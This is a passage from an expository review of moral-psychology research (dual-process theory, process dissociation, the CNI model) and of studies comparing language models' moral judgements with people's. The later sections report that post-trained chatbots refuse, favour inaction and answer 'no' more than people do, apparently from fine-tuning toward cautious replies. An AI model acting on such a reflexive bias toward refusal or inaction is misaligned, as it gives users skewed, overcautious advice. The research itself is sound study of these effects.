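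Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) separated aversion to actions from aversion to outcomes. According to Cushman's summary, participants rated how upset they would be by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife (a violent action without injury) and by seeing a footballer break a leg (an injury without violent action on their part). Aversion to the action strongly predicted refusing to sacrifice one person to save others, even when two years separated the tasks. Aversion to the injury predicted refusal weakly or not at all, though it correlated with concern for others. So people who refuse to push someone in such a dilemma may be responding more to the thought of pushing than to the victim's suffering.

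*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds a third process, a reflex to withdraw from anything that predicts something bad, to explain why people object more to harm used as a means than to harm that is a side effect. The reflex can interrupt planning and stop a person following a line of thought when it reaches something terrible. Suppose saving five people is worth +5 and killing one is worth −1. With complete planning, the sacrifice is worth +4 whether the death is a means or a side effect. If the death is a side effect, cutting off that line of thought removes only the −1 and leaves +5. If the death is the means of saving the five, the +5 comes later in the same line of thought, so it is lost too, leaving 0.

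Cushman explains the same distinction differently. Planning to use someone's death means adopting the subgoal of harming a person, and that subgoal has acquired a negative value of its own. This is plausible, but it shows how flexible the theory is. If an "action" can be anything from moving one's hands to choosing a subgoal, a researcher can usually find one whose history fits the judgement. Cushman does make a riskier prediction, that people will judge pushing someone with the hands to be worse than pushing them with the buttocks, even with the same contact and force, because people usually do harm with their hands.

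The learning account also helps explain omission bias. Stored values mostly concern things people do, so people have a ready-made aversion to giving someone poison but not to withholding the antidote. To condemn the omission fully, they may have to think through its consequences. In a brain-imaging study that Cushman cites, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions associated with controlled thought. There was no such relationship for harmful actions.

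Greene has since moved towards this vocabulary. Greene and Young (2020) place systems that represent the value of actions and outcomes at the centre of moral thinking, while keeping a contest between automatic and controlled processes. Cushman calls both kinds of value affective because they motivate behaviour, so his use of the word covers more than felt pleasure or displeasure. A reinforcement-learning program can store a value of −4.9 for an action and avoid that action, but nobody supposes that the program feels dread. Such values may operate through feeling in people, but a system can calculate them without it.

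### Kahane's objection to the word "utilitarian"

Guy Kahane and colleagues objected in 2015 to a different part of the usual interpretation, arguing that someone who accepts pushing a man off a bridge may have the impartial concern for everyone's welfare that utilitarianism requires, or may simply not be troubled by harming him.

In four studies, Kahane's team compared answers to sacrificial dilemmas with other signs of impartial concern. People who accepted more sacrifices were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business and had more psychopathic traits. They also gave less money to charity in one study and identified less with humanity as a whole. Accepting sacrifices did not predict the view that people should give up something of their own to help distant strangers. These findings are correlational, so some people may still accept a sacrifice because they care about those it would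 save, but a high acceptance rate cannot be treated as evidence of a general commitment to the greater good.

The objection also applies to an affect-free system. If it accepts more sacrifices than people do, it might give more weight to the lives saved or less weight to the harm. A single acceptance rate cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to this problem. They compared people's responses to two kinds of dilemma. In one, a harmful act produces better consequences overall, such as torturing a man to find a bomb that would kill a crowd. In the other, the same act does not, such as torturing him to find a device that would only spray the crowd with paint. Someone who cares about consequences should judge the two cases differently, while someone who rejects torture regardless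 of consequences should refuse in both.

The method describes each answer as the result of two possible steps. With probability U, the utilitarian inclination decides, and the person accepts the harm only if it maximizes welfare. If it does not decide, then with probability D the deontological inclination leads the person to reject the harm. If neither decides, the person accepts it. This gives two equations:

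- Rejection when harm does not maximize welfare = U + (1 − U) × D
- Rejection when harm maximizes welfare = (1 − U) × D

U, the tendency to follow the consequences, is the rejection rate for harms that do not maximize welfare minus the rejection rate for harms that do. D, the tendency to reject harm, is the second rate divided by 1 − U. Suppose someone rejects 90% of harms that do not maximize welfare and 60% of those that do. Then U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and D = 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86. This person has a strong tendency to reject harm and a weaker tendency to follow the consequences.

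Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U without changing D, while seeing photographs of the potential victims raised D without changing U. D was also higher in people with more empathic concern. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* cautions that the method still relies on people's final choices, which reveal little about how they reached them.

In 2018, Conway, Greene and colleagues reported that people with more psychopathic traits accepted sacrifices mainly because their D was low, not because their U was high. Since either a high U or a low D can lead someone to accept a sacrifice, they took this as evidence that acceptance does sometimes express concern for the greater good. This answers Kahane's point about what a sacrificial judgement can express, but supports the warning against inferring a motive from the raw rate of acceptance.

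### The CNI model

In both kinds of dilemma used in process dissociation, rejecting the harm means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening in anything would get a high D even with no interest in moral rules. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate this reluctance to act from concern for moral rules. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

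The model needs dilemmas in which a norm forbids action and dilemmas in which a norm requires it. In the torture example, participants judge whether they should torture the man in the first kind of dilemma, and whether they should stop a colleague who is about to torture him in the second. The researcher then varies the consequences of acting in both kinds.

The calculation again treats an answer as the result of steps. With probability C, the person chooses whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm. If the person uses neither consequences nor the norm, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. The table gives the resulting probability of acting in each kind of dilemma, with two invented responders as examples. Responder A has C = 0.2, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5, and Responder B has C = 0.2, N = 0 and I = 0.8.

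| Dilemma | Probability of acting | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting; acting has better consequences (torture to find the deadly bomb) | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 36% | 36% |
| Norm forbids acting; acting has worse consequences (torture to find the paint device) | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 16% | 16% |
| Norm requires acting; acting has better consequences (stop torture over the paint device) | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 84% | 36% |
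| Norm requires acting; acting has worse consequences (stop torture over the deadly bomb) | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 64% | 16% |

The footbridge case belongs in the top row. A and B each accept that kind of harm 36% of the time, so a standard test would find no difference between them. When a norm and the consequences both favour action, A acts 84% of the time and B only 36%. A usually refuses to torture because of a norm against it, whereas B tends not to get involved and will usually let a colleague torture someone for no good reason.

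Process dissociation would not have distinguished them either, because both reject 84% of harms that do not maximize welfare and 64% of those that do, so each has a U of 0.20 and a D of 0.80. In the CNI model's terms, D equals N + (1 − N) × I, so it combines respect for norms with reluctance to act.

The new model also changed the interpretation of earlier results. Gawronski and colleagues found that distraction increased the preference for inaction, with no reliable effect on C. This suggests that distracted people refuse more sacrifices because they become more reluctant to act in general, not because they stop weighing consequences. That challenges a main line of evidence for the dual-process theory, though the experiments used different dilemmas from those in Greene's 2008 study.

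### What critics say of the CNI model

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin published a detailed critique in 2020, arguing in part that participants may disagree with the researchers about what the norm is or which outcome is better. Someone might think that torture produces false confessions and so has worse consequences even when there is a deadly bomb. This person would care about consequences and still get a low C, because the researcher scored the answers against a different prediction.

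Baron and Goodwin also deny that a preference for inaction is an alternative to deontological judgement. Many moral rules forbid doing harm but do not require people to prevent it, so treating actions as worse than omissions may be part of what makes a judgement deontological. If so, the model is wrong to exclude this preference from N. Gawronski and colleagues defended the model in a reply the same year. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it affects how a researcher would interpret responder B, who might be following a rule against interfering rather than merely being passive.

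Another difficulty is that the size of each estimate depends on the order in which the model applies consequences and norms. Consequences come first, and the norm applies only if they do not decide the response. Reversing the order gives a model that fits responder A's four percentages equally well, but C rises from 0.20 to about 0.38 and N falls from 0.60 to 0.48. Neither order need match the order of a person's thoughts. Comparing two groups under the same version of the model is therefore safer than saying that someone is three times as sensitive to norms as to consequences.

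The model also assumes that C, N and I stay the same across all four kinds of dilemma. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer tested this assumption in 2023 by letting participants skip questions, and found violations. A person might well pay more attention to consequences when deciding whether to torture someone than when deciding whether to stop a colleague. A single value of C would then be an average that doesn't describe either decision.

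### Why no parameter measures emotion

The equations contain only the probabilities of different answers, so they give no grounds for treating D or N as the emotional part of a judgement and U or C as the rational part. A person could follow the norm against torture out of horror, habit, religious belief or respect for the law, and N would be the same. Compassion for the crowd could raise C. Fear of blame or uncertainty about what to do could raise I.

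Experiments that manipulate emotion can show whether it affects a parameter. Gawronski and colleagues found in 2018 that incidental happiness lowered N, while incidental sadness and anger had no significant effect on any of the three parameters. This suggests that some moods affect how people respond to norms, but if N measured emotion in general, sadness and anger would probably change it too. To link a parameter to integral emotion, a researcher would need to measure people's reactions to the dilemma itself separately, such as through skin conductance, and show that changing those reactions changes the parameter.

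A short computer program that was told only the type of each dilemma could choose its answers at random, using responder A's three probabilities. Over enough dilemmas, it would match A in all four rows of the table without reading the questions. If a language model has the same C, N and I as a group of people, it responds to norms, consequences and the choice between acting and not acting in similar proportions, but those values are compatible with strong emotion, weak emotion or none.

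## Comparing models' moral ratings with people's

The simplest way to compare a language model with people is to ask both to rate the same acts. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues did this in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 464 short scenarios from five published papers. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car, and the scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). After the model saw 16 other scenarios as examples, its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

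Dillion and colleagues had doubted that a model could match people's moral ratings. They suggested that the match arises because moral judgements depend heavily on whether someone acted intentionally, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim, and a scenario usually states these facts. This explanation does not involve emotion. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not.

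### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, whether or not the ratings are equal. The table gives invented ratings for six acts.

| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a neighbour's dog | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| Stealing a bicycle | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Jumping a queue | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Lending a neighbour a ladder | 1 | 2 | 3 |
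| Visiting a sick colleague | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Giving a kidney to a stranger | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's without matching them. Every rating from Model A is off by one point, but the correlation is 0.99. Model B rates poisoning a dog and jumping a queue as equally bad, and its ratings still correlate with people's at 0.93. When a test mixes terrible acts with admirable ones, a model can get a high correlation by doing little more than separating good from bad. Many distinctions that depend on affect are between one wrong and another, so a high overall correlation is weak evidence that a model draws them.

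A stricter measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, which also takes account of differences in average and spread. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* gives the formula:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of people's ratings + variance of the model's ratings + squared difference between the averages)

For the invented ratings, this gives 0.93 for Model A and 0.88 for Model B. Both figures still make the models look better than they are, because the acts' ratings vary so much that an error of a point or two seems small by comparison. Reporting the average error in points, which is 1 for both models, and checking individual pairs of acts is more informative.

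Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found errors of both kinds in real models. They compared two models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. One of the models was the version of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 comparison. The correlations were high again, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. Like Model A, the real models rated good acts too high and bad acts too low.

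One of the two models used only nine different scores for the 60 situations, and the other used 16. People's average ratings took 57 different values, partly because averaging hundreds of answers produces many fractions. But like Model B, the models also gave identical scores to situations that people judged very differently.

### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that models did well on the 2023 scenarios because similar wording was common in their training data. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios, so that the meaning changed but most of the text stayed the same. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions, and four models rated both. One was Centaur, which its developers had trained on about ten million answers from people in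 psychology experiments.

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Rewording a scenario moved people's average rating by 2.20 points on average, but it moved the models' ratings by only 0.42 (GPT-4o-mini) to 1.25 (Centaur). Some of the pairs were:

| Original and reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
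|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree / a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 / 0.80 | 3.78 / 3.61 |

Most of these pairs test reading comprehension more than emotional response. A person can understand why a prisoner's guilt matters without feeling anything. The pair about cats and rats comes closest to testing a distinction that depends on affect, because many people are fonder of cats, although the difference may also matter to people because rats spread disease. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the two versions differed by more than two points, but it still rated killing the rats as wrong.

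Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that people also had trouble making sense of the reworded scenarios, rating them as more confusing than the originals and disagreeing more about how moral the acts were. The team then wrote 72 new, more coherent variations on the 2023 scenarios, changing the harm, the help, the intention or the victim's vulnerability, and collected ratings from 727 Americans. Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios and 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. The models' average error was not significantly larger on the new scenarios.

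The reply weakens the earlier conclusion but doesn't overturn it. On the scenarios from the 2025 test, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger after rewording. Adjusting for confusion and disagreement reduced the increase to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs, the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from zero to one point.

Confusion is also an unlikely explanation for the prisoners, since both versions are easy to understand. But some people may have misread the reworded scenarios. On average, people rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection at 1.76, which suggests that many of them read "into" as "across".

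The 2026 paper reports the models' errors on old and new scenarios separately, which can hide errors in the difference between the two ratings. If a model rates an act one point too high and its reworded version one point too low, it misjudges the difference by two points.

Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, called the pessimism of Schröder and colleagues a "myopic mistake", arguing that developers fix such flaws quickly, but they did not retest the scenarios. They also described the models as more sensitive than people to small changes in the prompt, whereas Schröder and colleagues had found them less sensitive to changes in meaning.

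Models can be too sensitive to changes that don't affect meaning. Oh and Demberg asked LLaMa2-7B-chat, an early and fairly small model, to choose between outcomes for a self-driving car with failed brakes. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", it chose the first slightly more often. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences about whom to save nearly reversed.

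Those preferences had come partly from the design of an earlier experiment. In its scenarios, the option that spared old people came first about three times as often as the one that spared young people, so a model that always chose the first option would have seemed to favour the old. When Oh and Demberg balanced the order, some larger models, including GPT-4, still showed fairly consistent preferences, but many of these differed from those found in the earlier experiment.

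### When people disagree with each other

An average can also hide disagreement among people. If half of them call an act fine and half call it terrible, the average is near neutral, even if nobody thinks the act is neutral.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the full range of people's and models' answers. They collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. To stop models from relying on memory, they used posts from late 2024, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements. Ten models then each answered every dilemma as many times as people had.

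The best single models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points in how often they called the behaviour acceptable. The models were close to people when people nearly all agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models. On these dilemmas, they still tended to repeat one answer, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

Some of this pattern is built into the measure. A model that always gives the majority's answer is off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. The gap may therefore grow because models vary their answers too little on every case, even if they understand divisive cases as well as others.

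Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. The ten values the models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often brought up things like child welfare, communication and emotion. The forum's users are not a representative sample, but they seem to notice a wider range of considerations than the models do.

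Models recover some of the missing variety when researchers ask them to predict the spread of people's ratings. In their 2026 paper, Dillion and colleagues asked models to estimate how many people would choose each rating, or how widely the ratings would vary. These estimates were generally closer to the real spread of opinion than 500 repeated answers from the same model. GPT-5's estimates of the spread correlated with the real spread at 0.53, so they were useful but far from exact. However, a model that forecasts other people's judgements well could still give a narrow range of answers when a user asks for its own view.

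### The same verdict with different motives

Even if a model's verdicts match people's, it may attribute different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested this with a story about whistleblowing. Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper.

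The human answers came from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. Each person read one version of the story and rated Dr Bauer's moral character and possible motives on a six-point scale. The motives were duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and competitiveness, which here meant wanting to harm the colleague. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models. For each human sample, they collected 200 answers from each model to each version of the story. They told the models to answer as a person of a given age, gender and student status.

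The models mostly ranked Dr Bauer's character as people did. Across the four versions, their average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller human sample at 0.90 to 0.95. But a correlation over four averages is weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the character of a Dr Bauer who kept quiet (4.09) almost the same as that of one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

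The ratings of motives differed much more. The table shows how many points each average rating rose or fell when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
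| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

People thought better of Dr Bauer for reporting the fraud. They did not think the report came from a greater wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards Dr Schmitt. Every model rated Dr Bauer's wish to help higher when Dr Bauer reported the fraud, and no model's hostility rating rose as much as people's did. Rescaling the models' ratings would not remove these differences, because the ratings differ from people's in which motives they link to the report.

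The link between perceived hostility and lower character ratings was also significantly weaker in four of the five models than in people. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, when the other motives were equal. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which makes such links harder to estimate. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave identical duty ratings every time Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator.

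The larger human sample, whose instructions said they had heard about the events some time later, rated Dr Bauer's duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller sample did. The models' ratings barely changed between the two sets of instructions. However, the two human samples also differed in age and in how researchers recruited them, so the wording may not explain the difference.

Emotion could partly explain why people suspect a whistleblower's motives, since informing on a colleague may provoke resentment as well as approval. But Wu and Dreher did not measure emotion, and they do not claim to know why the models were more charitable. Post-training that rewards generous descriptions of people could also produce this difference. The researchers used only one story and did not register their analysis in advance. Still, the study provides a clear case in which similar verdicts go with different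 views of why someone acted.

### The Moral Turing Test

Other researchers have asked people to judge the models' answers directly. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its moral judgements from a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran a version with GPT-4 and a representative sample of 299 American adults in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). Participants read pairs of answers about whether and why an act was wrong, one by a university student and one by GPT-4. They rated the quality of the answers without knowing who had written them.

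People rated GPT-4's answers as more rational, trustworthy and intelligent. Schröder and colleagues report that people could still recognize the model's answers because these were less emotionally engaged. A calm tone is not a reliable sign of missing affect, since an instruction can easily change it and a person can also explain calmly why murder is wrong.

People may rate a model's moral answers highly as much for the writing as for the judgement. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the experiment, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style. In *A moral Turing test*, which used answers from GPT-3.5, researchers linked people's guesses about authorship and their agreement with the answers to features of the text, such as formal reasoning and talk of costs and benefits. We can learn a good deal from these experiments about how persuasive a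 model's explanations are, but much less about whether it draws the same distinctions between cases as people do, because a well-written explanation can support either verdict.

### Whether newer models close the gaps

Newer models match people's average ratings more closely. On the 144 scenarios in the 2026 paper by Dillion and colleagues, the mean squared error (the average squared difference from people's ratings) fell from 1.92 for GPT-3.5 to 1.00 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The square root of 1.00 is 1, so GPT-5 was typically off by about one point on a scale from −4 to 4. When the researchers split the human sample in half, the two halves' average ratings differed by 0.23 points on average. This figure is not strictly comparable with GPT-5's one point, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors, but GPT-5 was clearly further from people than one group of people was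 from another.

Of the four models, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's ratings (0.97), but Qwen-3-32B had the smallest error (0.57), so choosing a model by correlation would not have selected the most accurate one.

GPT-5's ratings were also neither too high nor too low on average, but this doesn't rule out errors that cancel out, such as rating good acts too high and bad acts too low.

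The whistleblower study gives no evidence that more capable models come closer to people's view of motives. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the five, had the smallest error in rating the wish to help, mainly because all its ratings changed little. The much larger gpt-oss-120b had the largest error. None of these experiments included models released in 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on one of those would need to repeat the comparison.

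### A procedure for comparing ratings

1. Write fresh scenarios and ask people how confusing they are before using them. GPT-5's guesses about which scenarios would confuse people correlated with their ratings at 0.81, so a model can help to screen drafts.
2. Put the scenarios in minimal pairs, which differ in one fact, such as whether someone caused a harm or failed to prevent it. Compare the model's difference within each pair with people's. For the prisoners, people's ratings differed by 3.95 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.05. Repeat each question with the options relabelled and in a different order, which should change nothing.
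3. Report the average error in points, separately for good and bad acts. Split the human sample in half and use the difference between the halves as a benchmark.
4. Compare the spread of answers as well as the average, and record whether the prompt asked for the model's own judgement or for a forecast of people's.
5. Ask people and the model to rate what might lie behind the verdict, such as motive, intention and harm, and check whether these ratings relate to the verdict in the same way. For an affect-dependent distinction, people should also rate how each case makes them feel.

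## Testing language models on sacrificial dilemmas

If missing affect influences language models the way it seems to influence patients with vmPFC damage, the models should accept harmful sacrifices more often than people do, especially when the harm is personal. Some models do accept them often, but others refuse nearly every time, and a refusal can have several causes that have little to do with a judgement about the harm.

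### The switch and the footbridge

*A moral Turing test* reports that two early models, both versions of GPT-3.5, accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones in Greene's scenarios, as people usually do.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four newer models on the switch and footbridge cases, 100 times per wording. One wording only named the case ("You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?"). Others described the case in full, or asked whether the act was morally permissible. o3-mini and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

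| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, named only | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Switch, described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Switch, "permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Footbridge, named only | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Footbridge, described | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
| Footbridge, "permissible?" | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies when the prompt only named the switch case, so its 14% acceptance rate doesn't show that it was reluctant to throw the switch. When the prompt described the case, it always threw the switch and never pushed. This 100-point gap exaggerates the human distinction, which Awad and colleagues measured at 30 points. The reasoning models also refused often when the prompt only named the footbridge case. When the prompt described it, o3-mini accepted the push 71% of the time, about the rate at which the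 vmPFC patients accepted high-conflict sacrifices. This only weakly supports the prediction, because the healthy men in McCormick's study accepted nearly as many.

GPT-4o-mini called the push permissible but would not recommend it. A person could hold both views, but the model also answered "yes" to every switch question, even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may have been biased towards answering "yes". The figures also change over time. GPT-4o's "yes" rate for the named switch case fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt and model version.

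*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Offered a choice between pushing a man, throwing a switch and doing nothing, both models chose the switch. Among the people, 34% chose the switch, 27% chose to push and 39% chose to do nothing. When asked only whether to push the man, both models chose not to, as did 59% of a separate group of 610 people.

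The models sometimes accepted direct harm. Both would take a hospital director's own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, which 55.5% of people found acceptable. Both also opposed moving the son to a better hospital if that would fatally infect nurses, although 47% of people would have moved him. A general preference for doing nothing cannot explain the first answer, since removing the ventilator is an act. The models were also inconsistent about such acts. ChatGPT gave taking an unrelated young man off a ventilator to save five a moral rating of only 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

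Barabadi and colleagues recorded one answer per case, and when a model declined to choose, they prompted it again. A single "no" could come from a model that answers "no" 55% of the time or from one that always does, so these answers cannot be compared closely with the percentages of people who gave each answer. Newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude made the same choices as the older ones 82% and 71% of the time, respectively.

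### What a "no" can mean

A model that answers "no" to "Do you push the man?" rejects the harm, recommends doing nothing and uses the word "no". A researcher has to ask about the same harm in several ways to find out which of these explains the answer.

Suppose gas from a burst tank is flowing into a brewery cellar where five people are trapped. In one version, opening a vent would divert the gas into a storeroom and kill the one person there. In another, the only way to stop the gas is to shove a large man into the duct, which would kill him. The table gives the answers that different tendencies would produce if each operated alone.

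| Question | Human-like distinction | Rule against all killing | Preference for inaction | Habit of saying "no" | Saving the most lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you open the vent? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do you shove the man? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A workmate is about to shove him. Do you stop her? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do you leave the man alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

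The shoving question, which has the form of the footbridge case, separates only the last column from the others. Across all four questions, each tendency produces a different pattern of answers. Real models will give mixed answers, so the researcher would compare percentages.

Researchers need a further check for refusals learned in post-training. An open refusal is easy to recognize, and Himmelreich exposed it by asking for a judgement instead of advice. But they can detect a plain "no" learned in post-training only by comparing the model with the same model before post-training.

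### Stronger omission bias than people's

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies that address several of these possibilities. In the first, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

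*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This is evidence against the models following a simple rule against harm, since such a rule would not have held them back when acting broke no moral rule. The result fits a general preference for inaction, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the patients.

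In dilemmas about self-interest, this preference for inaction can look like altruism. In one example, someone must decide whether to quit a job that they hate but that helps many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required a change. The models also chose it about half the time when it required a change, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Averaged over both cases, the models look much more altruistic than people, but the whole difference comes from cases where altruism required no change.

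The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again preferred inaction, and they also tended to answer "no" whichever option "no" stood for. The third study found both biases in everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. For example, a model might say "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay in the meeting. This kind of rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

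The "no" bias may not be specific to morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing the neutral answer labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English, depending on the model. A model with this bias may reject the push in the footbridge case simply because the question calls for a yes or no answer.

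In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed a strong omission bias and a strong bias towards answering "no". Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that these biases came from the company's efforts to align the model with what it and its users considered good behaviour. Perhaps the people who compared replies preferred cautious advice, and the model learned to give it.

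This is the best evidence that post-training causes the extra reluctance, since the chatbot and the base model learned from the same original text, but it covers only one family of models. Base models also have less training in answering questions, and a model that answers partly at random will show little bias of any kind. Centaur makes random answering a less likely explanation, because its developers had trained it to answer questions and it still lacked the biases.

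### Reversing what happens by default

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the model has to say whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model has to say whether the driver will stop the friend.

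A model that favours ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and one that favours leaving the deer alive should answer "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, because the two answers favour opposite outcomes and both choose inaction. They count "yes" to both as action bias.

Omission bias ranged from 6% of pairs for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in 18%. Larger models showed it less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 11% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Gemini-2.0-Flash had a low rate of omission bias but still answered inconsistently, saying "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs.

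These rates come from unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the scenarios where the answers clearly conflicted. Eight models averaged 30% omission bias on these scenarios and 12% on a sample of the excluded ones. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the models prefer inaction more than people do.

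The design rules out open refusal by forbidding it in the instructions, but it does not separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". Doing nothing is the "no" answer in both versions, so a model that always said "no" would score 100%. GPT-4o's low score is consistent with this concern, because it was the only model without the "no" bias in an earlier draft of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help separate the two, because "yes" would mean doing nothing.

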